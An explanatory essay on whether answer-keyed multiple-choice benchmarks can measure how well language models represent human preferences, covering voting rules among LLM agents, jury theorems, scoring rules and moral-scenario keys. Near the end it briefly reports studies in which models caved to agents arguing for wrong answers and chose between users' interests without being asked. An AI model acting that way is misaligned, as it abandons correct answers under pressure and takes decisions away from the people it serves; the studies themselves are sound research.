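# Can Multiple-Choice Benchmarks with Fixed Correct Answers Measure How Well Preferences Are Represented?

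## What is the difference between a correct answer and a preference?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to what users type. Researchers and developers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in which one option counts as correct. But people also ask language models about matters that have no correct option, such as which policy a government should fund or how much risk a saver should accept. People disagree on these matters without anyone being mistaken. A test score doesn't show whose view a model's reply reflects, so some researchers have begun to measure how well a reply, or a decision that several models reach together, represents what people prefer.

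A chemistry test might include the question "Which element has the symbol Na: (A) nitrogen, (B) sodium, (C) neon or (D) nickel?" A city survey might include the question "Which one project should Zurich spend 10,000 Swiss francs on: (A) more night buses to Oerlikon, (B) more trees around Bellevue, (C) a music studio in Affoltern or (D) a car-free Langstrasse?" These four projects come from a list of 24 that Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) put to 180 students in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. The researchers had adapted the list from Zurich's own participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget.

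The two questions look alike, but for the chemistry question a test-writer can draw up an answer key, which names one option per question as correct. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses the usual terms "gold answer" for the option in the key and "distractors" for the others, which are wrong but plausible enough to catch a misunderstanding. All three distractors above begin with N, which catches anyone who guesses from the letter. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which it chooses the gold answer, so a model that does this on 85 questions out of 100 has an accuracy of 85 per cent.

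Nobody can write such a key for the project question. A resident who works late may put the night buses first, and a neighbour on a hot, treeless street may put the trees first. Each has a preference, a ranking of the options that can differ from another person's without either being mistaken. A vote can still show how many residents favour each option. Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 choose the buses, 30 the trees, 20 the music studio and 10 the car-free street. Those residents are the reference population, the people whose preferences the model's answers are compared with, and the split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent is their answer distribution. A model has an answer distribution too, and one way to find it is to ask the model the same question many times and count the replies.

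A poll on the chemistry question would also produce a distribution, with perhaps 70 residents in 100 picking sodium. The answer key would stay the same even if only 30 picked it. The project question has no standard other than the residents' votes, so the standard changes when their votes do.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction slightly differently. It counts an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is only reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. This definition is practical, but under the agreement criterion, a widely shared preference could count as a correct answer. If 95 residents in 100 wanted the night buses, the other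 five would not be wrong in the way that someone who answers "neon" is wrong.

Although a preference is neither true nor false, a statement about who holds it can be. For example, anyone with access to the ballots can check whether 40 of these 100 residents chose the buses. Researchers can therefore measure preferences even though there are no correct ones, but they have to collect data on what people prefer.

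An answer key does not prove that a question has a correct answer. Balepur and colleagues reproduce a question from a commonsense benchmark about Ash, who passes a test after failing it once. The model must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The key lists "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible, so a model that agrees with them is marked wrong.

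Voting theory has long dealt with both kinds of question. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of what a vote is. On one view, some candidates really are better than others, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out a version of this in which each voter has a better than even chance of ranking two candidates correctly. If three people each have a 70 per cent chance of getting the chemistry question right, and they err independently on a choice between two options, their majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. On this view, disagreement is error, and voting filters some of it out. On the other view, voters simply have their own preferences, and the vote is meant to find a compromise that serves them as well as possible. The ballots and the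 counting method may be identical in both cases.

In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had groups of agents, each a copy of a language model, vote on exam questions. They noted as a limitation that such tests have predetermined correct answers, while groups also decide matters with no absolute right or wrong. For future work, they proposed a benchmark of "preference representativeness" to replace true-or-false judgments.

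### Three senses of representativeness

Zhao and colleagues did not define the term, which needs a definition. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of disputes and conclude that it has no single precise meaning. Statisticians have used it for a sample that reproduces the proportions of a population, or one that includes every sort of case. It can also mean "typical". In politics, it concerns who may stand for whom. Three senses matter for language models, and a model can succeed in one and fail in another.

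The first is matching. A model represents a population in this sense if its answers fall in the same proportions as the people's. Over many runs of the project question, a matching model would choose the buses about 40 per cent of the time, the trees about 30 per cent, and so on. A model that chose the buses every time would give the most popular answer and would still match badly, since it would put 100 per cent where the residents put 40. Sorensen and colleagues call the property distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as

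P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the reference population. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of people in g who give it.

It is hard to choose which population the letter g should stand for. In the Zurich projects it could be the 180 students, all adult residents or only people who live near the Langstrasse, and each choice sets a different target. For models in general use, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists several candidates: global users, local communities, domain experts or historically marginalized groups. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about ChatGPT, which has no obvious target population. They add that a matching model will repeat a common opinion more often than a rare one, even when the common opinion is harmful. These objections have less force against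 matching as a measurement than against matching as a goal for a product, provided the researcher says which population was the standard.

Coverage is the extent to which a single answer includes the views that people hold. A model asked about the project money could set out the case for each of the four projects in a few sentences. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Their window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesizes all of them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They found six distinct viewpoints among the people they surveyed on a question about gun control in the United States, so a reply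 that reflected only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The basic version of the score weights every viewpoint equally, so a view that 5 per cent of people hold counts as much as one that 61 per cent hold.

A model can succeed fully at matching and fail at coverage, or the reverse. A model that matches the residents perfectly over 100 runs may name only one project in each run, so any one user sees a single view. A reply that lays out all four cases covers everything but doesn't show how many people support each. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a badly drawn window can create false balance by presenting a fringe position as equal to a common one, and they suggest that the reply also state how much support each view has. Their definition of coverage assumes long answers, which is one reason they keep matching as a separate idea for short ones.

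The remaining sense applies to group decisions, where an outcome is representative if it gives each part of the group its due. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) illustrates the problem with Circleville, an imaginary city of four districts with $400,000 to spend. Residents vote only for projects in their own district. Northside has the most people, so its projects all get the most votes, and a rule that funds projects in order of votes spends the entire budget there. The 280,000 residents of the other three districts get nothing. The paper starts from the intuition that a group making up a given fraction of the voters deserves to control the same fraction of the budget. Circleville's result fails that standard even though every ballot was valid and the count was accurate. Most cities with participatory budgeting use a rule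 of this type, according to Yang and colleagues.

A model can reproduce a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 by giving different replies on different runs, but a city with money for only one project has to pick one, and at least 60 of the 100 residents will not get their first choice. The city can reflect the proportions only if it has several projects to fund or several decisions to make. Sorensen and colleagues' kinds of pluralism describe a model's replies, so they do not determine what outcome would be fair for a group.

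Their third kind, steerable pluralism, means that a model's reply faithfully reflects the perspective a user names, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A tester tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, then checks whether the reply follows that priority coherently. The reply doesn't have to mention other views, and the tester doesn't have to measure how common the priority is.

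Steering can even bring back something close to an answer key. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a moral dilemma may have only one faithful answer once the tester has fixed an ethical framework. If the tester names a population instead, the disagreement returns, because its members differ among themselves. Treating a label as a person is also risky, because a model that answers "as a young woman from Zurich" may produce a stereotype, and a broad label hides differences among the people it describes.

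### Whose preferences?

People often confuse representing someone's preferences with having preferences of one's own. An experiment with the Zurich projects shows how easily this happens. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) gave the 24 projects to 180 simulated voters for each of two models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. The prompt told the model that it was a university student in Zurich and asked which projects it "would personally like" to see funded. The researchers compared the simulated ballots with those of the 180 real students.

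One can read such ballots as a record of what the model favours or as a forecast of what students want. As forecasts, some of the results were far off. The GPT-4 voters gave the free bicycle-repair workshops more than five times the share of votes that the students did, and gave none to a children's festival that some students had supported. As a record of the model's leanings, the same figures cannot be wrong in that way, because they describe only the model. A model's leanings can be firm and repeatable without matching those of any group of people, and a model with no stable favourite among the projects might still predict quite accurately how the students' votes were split. Measuring representativeness does not require deciding whether a model's leanings are preferences in the full human sense.

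The proposal by Zhao and colleagues does not make clear whose preferences should be represented. Their example of a decision without a correct answer is measuring bias in agents, which involves aggregating the individual agents' "preferences." A voting rule could represent ten agents' votes perfectly and still produce a result that hardly any resident of Zurich would support. If the aim is to represent people, the reference population must consist of people who have been asked what they prefer.

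### Format and scoring rule

The phrase "multiple-choice benchmark" tends to conflate the format of a reply with the way it is scored. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task for the model to do plus a metric for scoring it. Multiple choice is part of the task, since it restricts the form of the reply, and an answer key is part of the scoring. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 40.0 per cent used multiple choice at least in part, while 81.3 per cent relied at least in part on exact matching, in which a reply earns the mark only if it agrees with a reference answer. So at least 41 per cent scored replies by exact match without using multiple choice at all. In GSM8K, for example, the model writes its own short answers to school mathematics problems, and the grader compares them with the key.

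*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) removes the options from existing multiple-choice tests because they can give the answer away. A model answers each question in its own words, and a second model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This method still needs a fixed correct answer, so it works well for the sodium question but not for the question about night buses, which has no reference answer.

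The opposite change keeps the options and drops the answer key. Opinion surveys have this form, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks built from them, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. A model receives a survey question with its possible answers, and its score depends on how closely its distribution of answers matches that of the people who took the survey. The gun-control example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues differs from an examination in both respects, since it uses free text and has no key. A researcher could use either format for the project question, by keeping its four options and comparing the model's shares with the residents' 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, or by asking for a paragraph and checking which of the four cases the paragraph makes.

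## What did the study that raised the question test, and what could it not show?

Zhao and colleagues came to representativeness through an engineering problem. Developers often have several language-model agents work on one task, and the agents must eventually settle on a single answer. The researchers wanted to know how existing systems choose that answer, and whether other voting methods would produce better ones.

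The researchers surveyed 52 multi-agent systems, most of them from 2023. In 23, one agent made the final decision, usually because the developers had given it the role of leader, judge or planner. Thirteen used plurality voting, in which the researchers included unanimous agreement. One system maximized a numerical payoff set from outside, and the other 15 had no procedure for group decisions or did not specify one. None of the systems that voted used agents' second or third choices, so the researchers wrote a program, GEDI (General Electoral Decision-making Interface), which collects a full ranking from every agent and applies a voting rule to the rankings.

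The study tested GEDI on exam questions. For each question, ten agents independently ranked all the options from best to worst. All ten ran on the same model, and their instructions differed only in an opening line that gave each agent its own "rater" number. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the agents could still return different rankings. GEDI combined the ten rankings into one group ranking. The group's answer was marked correct if the first option in that ranking matched the answer key, and the order of the other options did not affect accuracy.

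### Four ways to count the same ballots

The voting rules differ in how much of each ballot they use. Suppose 11 voters rank three options. Five rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and four rank them C, B, A.

Plurality counts only first-place votes. A has five, C has four and B has two, so A wins even though six of the 11 voters ranked it last.

The Borda count assigns points by rank. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. B gets 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 13 points, while A and C get 10 each, so B wins.

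Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot. B has the fewest, with two, so it drops out. Both ballots go to C, which then beats A six to five.

Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. B beats C by seven to four and A by six to five, and C beats A by six to five. The rule accepts these results from the most lopsided to the closest, and skips any that contradict the ones it has already accepted. None of these results conflict, so B wins, followed by C and then A.

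Now suppose the ballots are answers to an exam question whose answer key lists B as correct. Borda and ranked pairs get the question right, and the other two rules get it wrong. With the same ballots, only plurality would be right if the key listed A, and only instant-runoff would be right if it listed C.

If A, B and C are the night buses, the trees and the music studio from the Zurich list, there is no answer key, so accuracy is undefined for all four rules. People can still argue about which rule to use. A has the most first choices, B would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote, and C has a majority once the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated. Each is a reason to call that option the group's choice, but accuracy scores can't be used to weigh these reasons against each other.

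### What the accuracy scores showed

Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with eight models on three benchmarks: 5,700 questions from MMLU, a four-option test that covers 57 subjects; 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options; and 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge. As a baseline, they drew one of the ten ballots at random and used its first choice, which approximates the accuracy of a single agent. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

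| Model and benchmark | One random ballot | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4, ARC-Challenge | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU-Pro | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU-Pro | 43.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
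| Qwen-1.5-110B, MMLU | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Voting usually improved accuracy, but the size of the gain varied widely. GPT-4 gained 6.9 points on MMLU with plurality and less than one point on MMLU-Pro with any ranked rule. Part of the MMLU gain may have only made up for accuracy that GPT-4 lost by having to rank the options. When GPT-4 scored each option instead, its accuracy on MMLU rose considerably even with a single agent.

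The choice of voting rule mattered much less than the decision to vote. On MMLU, GPT-4 had exactly the same accuracy under three of the four rules, probably because copies of one model often agree on their first choice. When more than half the ballots rank the same option first, plurality, instant-runoff and ranked pairs always select it, and only Borda can select a different one. The 11 voters above were chosen to make the rules pick different winners, which was probably uncommon in these groups.

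A few of the gains were also measured on only a small part of the benchmark. GEDI processed a question only if all ten agents had returned a complete ranking in the right format. Llama-3-8B met this condition on 317 of the 1,172 ARC questions, so its gain of 5.4 points under instant-runoff comes from about a quarter of the questions.

In one analysis, the researchers checked how often the correct answer was among the group's top two or three options. Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at pushing wrong answers to the bottom. In another test, they replaced some of the agents with voters who filled in their ballots at random, and most rules performed well until four of the ten were random. Both results are useful for judging reliability, but they depend on the answer key. The key also doesn't rank the wrong options, so placing neon above nickel on the sodium question counts as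 no better or worse than the reverse.

### Arrow's theorem

To argue for using more voting rules, Zhao and colleagues considered accuracy and also compared the rules against criteria from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. One is the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. B meets that condition in the 11-voter example but loses under both plurality and instant-runoff.

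Another criterion, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a group's ranking of two options not depend on whether a third is available. Plurality voting violates it in the same example. If C is withdrawn, B beats A by six to five, so the winner changes from A to B although no voter has changed their mind about those two.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such defects are unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect every unanimous preference, satisfy the independence criterion and avoid giving one voter all the power. Zhao and colleagues took this as a reason to offer a range of rules, but their accuracy figures cannot show which defect a group should accept.

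*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) treats each agent's solution as its preference and concludes from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way to decide exists. The review then proposes judging the available methods by their benchmark performance. But if a benchmark has an answer key, the aim is to find the keyed answer rather than to represent preferences, and a best method for doing that can exist.

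Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive one. They assume that agents err independently once the correct answer is given, and that the order of the options has been shuffled. The method with the highest expected accuracy then gives each agent a weight of

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)],

where K is the number of options and x is the agent's accuracy. On a four-option test, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 3.3, one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets about 1.9, and one that guesses at random gets zero. Two of the 70 per cent agents can just outvote the better one. If all the agents are equally accurate, the best method is an ordinary vote with equal weights. None of this carries over to the residents of Zurich, who have no accuracy from which to work out a weight. If their votes count equally, the reason has to be a political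 one.

### Why voting corrects errors

The usual argument for majority voting on exam questions is the Condorcet jury theorem. If three voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. These add up to 0.784, the earlier figure of 78 per cent. The majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time with five voters and 92.2 per cent with 11, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

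The theorem requires each voter to do better than chance. If three voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding more voters makes it worse. The theorem also requires that the voters' errors be independent and that one of the options be correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind all theorems of this kind.

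The calculation is impossible without that assumption. A resident who wants more trees does not have a 70 per cent chance of being right about it, so there is no number to put into the formula. The theorem also implies that when the majority is right, everyone who voted against it has made a mistake, and the group loses nothing by ignoring them. That is sensible for the sodium question, but on the project question the people who lose the vote still want what they wanted before, and the theorem offers no way to decide whether the outcome should give them anything.

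### Ten ballots from one model

Independence is a demanding assumption even where a correct answer exists. In a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The assumption is clearly a problem for copies of a language model. If three copies always gave the same answer, their majority would be right no more often than one copy.

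Real copies vary, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, worked out what a vote does with that variation. They model each agent as drawing its answer from the same set of probabilities. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the runner-up, and let K be the number of options. If the number of agents N is greater than K/Δ², the chance that the vote picks the correct answer is at least

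1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²].

This bound approaches 1 as N grows, provided the correct answer is the model's most probable one, even if its probability is below one half. With four options and a gap of 0.2, the bound applies to groups of more than 100 agents, and the researchers give a separate result for smaller groups. By the same reasoning, if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a larger vote among copies makes the error more likely.

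If a model matched the Zurich residents perfectly, it would pick the buses in 40 per cent of runs and each of the other projects less often. A plurality vote among 1,000 copies of that model would pick the buses almost every time. This concentration on one answer is why voting helps on exam questions, but here it removes the spread of answers that made the model representative in the matching sense.

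Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often with more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. In that study, a majority vote among 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The best single model was 90.5 per cent accurate.

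Using more models does not guarantee more evidence about people's preferences either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used eight models to predict which of two replies people would prefer when both contained advertising. Some of the models agreed with one another much more than with the rest, so adding a model did not necessarily add an independent measurement. A majority vote of all eight did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

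The ten ballots in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues therefore record one model's confidence and the order in which it would choose the answers. The researchers did not present the ballots as the preferences of ten people, and they are not. The researchers remark that a human voter may find some fulfilment in taking part whatever the result, but an agent cannot, so the only reason to add agents is to get a better outcome. They also state that their work does not support using agents as representatives to replace human judgment in real democratic decisions.

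### The limitation and the proposal

In their limitations section, Zhao and colleagues write that multiple-choice question answering "is not fully aligned with collective decision-making" for two reasons. The first is that language models had ranked the options of multiple-choice questions inconsistently, which casts some doubt on the lower rankings on every ballot. The second is that most multiple-choice benchmarks have predetermined correct answers.

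The study suggests measuring "preference representativeness" instead, but only in a single sentence, as one possible direction for future work. The proposal does not include a set of questions, a reference population or a scoring rule. Every group the study tested also ran on a single model, a limitation that matters just as much for anyone who wants to take up the proposal. Groups of different models would add variety, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that they would not represent a population.

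### Later studies kept the answer key

Research on how agents should combine their answers has grown since 2024, and nearly all of it still measures success against an answer key. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting methods with three consensus methods, in which agents talk until enough of them agree. It used six tasks with reference answers and held everything else constant. Consensus did 2.8 per cent better on knowledge tasks, and voting did 13.2 per cent better on reasoning tasks. Most of the reasoning gain came from two of the three tasks. On murder mysteries, voting averaged 54.8 per cent and consensus 28.4 per cent, while on another task the two were almost level.

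One finding raises doubts about whether the agents' ballots expressed their preferences. Under approval voting, where a voter may support any number of options, the agents often approved everything, and 59 per cent of the discussions ended without a decision.

The best method also changes with the model. *L-MAD* (2026) found that on legal reasoning, voting beat consensus for small models and usually lost to it for large ones. *When Agents Disagree* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 study's voting rules to medical diagnosis, with five differently prompted agents all running on the same model. Scoring the options was the most accurate voting method for four of the five models tested, but in the 2024 experiments it often did worse than picking a single ballot at random. A result about which rule is most accurate does not seem to generalize well, even among questions with fixed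 correct answers.

Some of these studies scored preference data in the same way. Choi and colleagues included HH-RLHF, a collection in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI system, and reported the agents' accuracy on it alongside their accuracy in arithmetic. Ai and colleagues did the same with UltraFeedback, another collection of compared replies. Their weighted vote, which assumes that each pair has one true label, raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent. Such a score measures how often the agents picked the recorded favourite, not whether they would have split between the two replies as people do.

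The answer key also determines what counts as a failure of the group. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) looked for ways to recover correct answers that most agents had rejected, which makes sense only if someone knows which answers are correct. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, deliberately chose datasets with definitive answers. They had one agent decide after reading the opinions of five others, and told some of those five to argue for a wrong answer. For most models, accuracy collapsed once three of the five were arguing for a wrong answer. Giving way to the others is an error on an exam question, but it may be a reasonable compromise when a group is choosing a project to fund.

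As of December 2026, no follow-up appears to have built the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues asked for, though a few studies have come close. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives a model a preference ranking and the other voters' ballots, then tests whether it can find the ballot that elects the highest-ranked candidate who can still win. The preferences are specified in the problem, and a computer can check the answer.

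In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) object, much as the 2024 study did, that benchmarks assume a correct answer exists. They gave models incomplete rankings and asked questions that the rankings could not settle, such as whether a person prefers one item to another when the rankings don't connect the two. The models often committed to an answer anyway. But the test accepts only "cannot be determined" as a response to such a question, so each of these questions still has a fixed correct answer.

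In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models the ratings of two users who had to share one choice, in cases where two reasonable rules disagree. For example, if the users rate one film 10 and 4 and another 6 and 6, the first has the higher total, but the second leaves the less satisfied user better off. When not told how to weigh the two users, the models still recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. All three could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use, but they favoured different outcomes when left to choose. Du recorded which rule each recommendation agreed with and treated neither as correct. Without an answer key, the study can show that a model has made the choice for the users, but not how well it represents them.

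## Why can accuracy against an answer key not measure representativeness?

Du's study had no answer key because neither film was the correct answer. A researcher could still make a key by holding a vote on each question and marking the winner as correct. A model's accuracy would then be the share of questions on which it agrees with the majority. That share would not measure how well the model represents people, as an example with two options shows.

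Suppose 60 per cent of a population prefers A and 40 per cent prefers B, so the answer key lists A as correct. One model answers A every time. A second answers A in 60 per cent of runs and B in 40 per cent, matching the population's split. The first model's accuracy is 100 per cent, and the second's is 60 per cent.

Total variation distance ranks the two models in the opposite order. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two answer distributions, and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. The distance from the population is 0 for the second model and ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4 for the model that always answers A, so 40 per cent of that model's answers would have to change from A to B to match the population.

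For a question with two options, A and B, let p be the share of the population that prefers A, and q the probability that the model answers A. If the key lists A, the model's expected accuracy is q, which does not depend on p, and its total variation distance from the population is |q − p|. Answering A more often raises the model's accuracy, but once q is larger than p, each gain takes the model further from the population.

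Populations that split 51/49 and 99/1 between A and B produce the same key, because the key records only the majority answer. It omits the size of the majority, which is part of what the researcher set out to measure. A model that always answers A scores 100 per cent on both, although its distance is 0.49 from the first population and 0.01 from the second. If two people in every 100 in the first population switch from A to B, the key changes to B and the model's accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero, while its distance rises only from 0.49 to 0.51.

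With more options, the key also omits how people divide among the losing ones. On the Zurich question, where the residents split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, a model that matches this split has an accuracy of 40 per cent. A model that picks the night buses 40 per cent of the time and the car-free street the other 60 per cent has the same accuracy, even though its distance from the residents' split is 0.5.

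This argument is about representativeness in the matching sense, but accuracy can't measure coverage either, because a single letter can't contain several views. For a group decision, if a city had already chosen plurality voting, the answer key could mark buses as correct. The score would then only show whether the model can apply plurality voting, not whether the city should use it.

### Using each person's answer as the key

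Even if the test keeps every vote, a model that always answers A scores higher than one that matches the respondents. With 100 respondents, the test would contain 100 copies of the question, 60 with A as the key and 40 with B. The model that always answers A scores 60 per cent. The matching model, which answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, is right on 60 per cent of the A copies and 40 per cent of the B copies, so it scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52 per cent.

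The expected accuracy is now pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with q whenever p is more than one half. Always giving the majority's answer therefore scores best, even at a 51/49 split, where it scores 51 per cent and the matching model scores 50.02. On the Zurich question, always giving the majority's answer scores 40 per cent and matching scores 30. Similarly, if it rains on 40 per cent of days and nothing distinguishes one day from another, a forecaster who may only say "rain" or "dry" will be right most often by saying "dry" every day.

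The calculation assumes that the model has no information about individual respondents. In some experiments, the model receives this information and has to give a particular person's answer, which is a different task.

### Letting the model state probabilities

A forecaster can do better by saying "40 per cent chance of rain", and a model can likewise state a probability for each option, but the scoring rule still matters. Suppose a model's score is the probability it gave to the respondent's actual answer. If it states a probability r for A, its expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is the same formula as before, so the model would score best by giving A a probability of 1.

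A proper scoring rule is one under which the best expected score comes from stating the true probabilities. The Brier loss, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, has this property. It is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If a respondent chose A, the ideal forecast was 1 for A and 0 for B, and the loss is (1 − r)² + (1 − r)² = 2(1 − r)². If the respondent chose B, the loss is 2r². The average over the population is

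L(r) = 2p(1 − r)² + 2(1 − p)r².

The derivative of this expression is 4(r − p), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability r equals the population's share p. For a 60/40 split, stating 60 per cent for A gives an expected loss of 0.48, and stating 100 per cent for A gives 0.80.

The table compares four models on the 60/40 question. For the Brier loss, each model states as probabilities the shares in the first column.

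| Model's answers | Accuracy, majority key | Accuracy, each person's answer | Total variation distance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 100% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 60% | 52% | 0 | 0.48 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B every time | 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.20 |

A coin toss is much closer to this population than the model that always answers A, but it is less accurate with either kind of key.

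Even a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.48 here, because the respondents disagree. The loss equals 2p(1 − p) + 2(r − p)², where the first term depends only on the population and the second is twice the square of the total variation distance. At 99/1 the first term is about 0.02, so a researcher who compared raw losses across questions would wrongly conclude that a perfect model did worse on questions where people are more divided. Subtracting the first term from each loss corrects for this.

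Researchers already use scores of this kind. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) trains a program to recognize emotions in text by comparing its probabilities with the share of people who chose each emotion. It uses cross-entropy, a logarithmic loss that is also proper. Others compare the two distributions directly. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes Learning with Disagreements, a series of research competitions that use the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Survey-based benchmarks take a similar approach.

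Accuracy cannot measure representativeness because it compares a single answer from the model with a single entry in a key. The multiple-choice format is not the obstacle, since the question and its two options are the same in every column of the table.

### Keys that record a norm

Some well-known benchmarks have answer keys for questions about morals and customs. MMLU, one of the three benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, has a subject called Moral Scenarios. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one narrator drives very fast on a racetrack and another does so in the suburbs. The model has to say which of them does something "clearly morally wrong", and the intended answer is only the one in the suburbs.

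The example ends there, but *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) quotes a longer version of the question, about what is wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The added words turn a moral question into a factual one about a particular population at a particular time, so someone who rejects those standards could still answer correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe the purpose as "predicting widespread moral intuitions". A high score is therefore evidence that a model can identify a prevailing norm, but it does not show how many people hold the norm or whether the model would follow it. A low score is harder to interpret because the question format substantially hurt the performance of one tested model.

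The scenarios come from the ETHICS dataset, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which makes a good case for keys of this kind. The researchers deliberately left out moral dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They kept a short scenario about everyday morality only if at least four of the five people who relabelled it agreed. They took longer scenarios from an internet forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. When 95 per cent of people agree, a key loses little, since a model that always gives the majority's answer is only 0.05 away from the population. Such a key is also a useful test of whether a model can recognize what nearly everyone considers wrong.

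The labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The researchers asked annotators in India to relabel the everyday scenarios, and the Indian majority agreed with 93.9 per cent of the original labels. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, so the true agreement may be higher. But the Indian annotators also spoke English, so the result is little evidence about people who don't.

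Agreement among five people is much weaker evidence than agreement among 100. If a population splits 60/40 on a question and five people drawn from it at random answer, there is about a 42 per cent chance that at least four will agree. In about a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority's answer. Even if the population splits evenly, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that at least four will agree. A "four out of five" rule therefore removes many divided questions but keeps many others.

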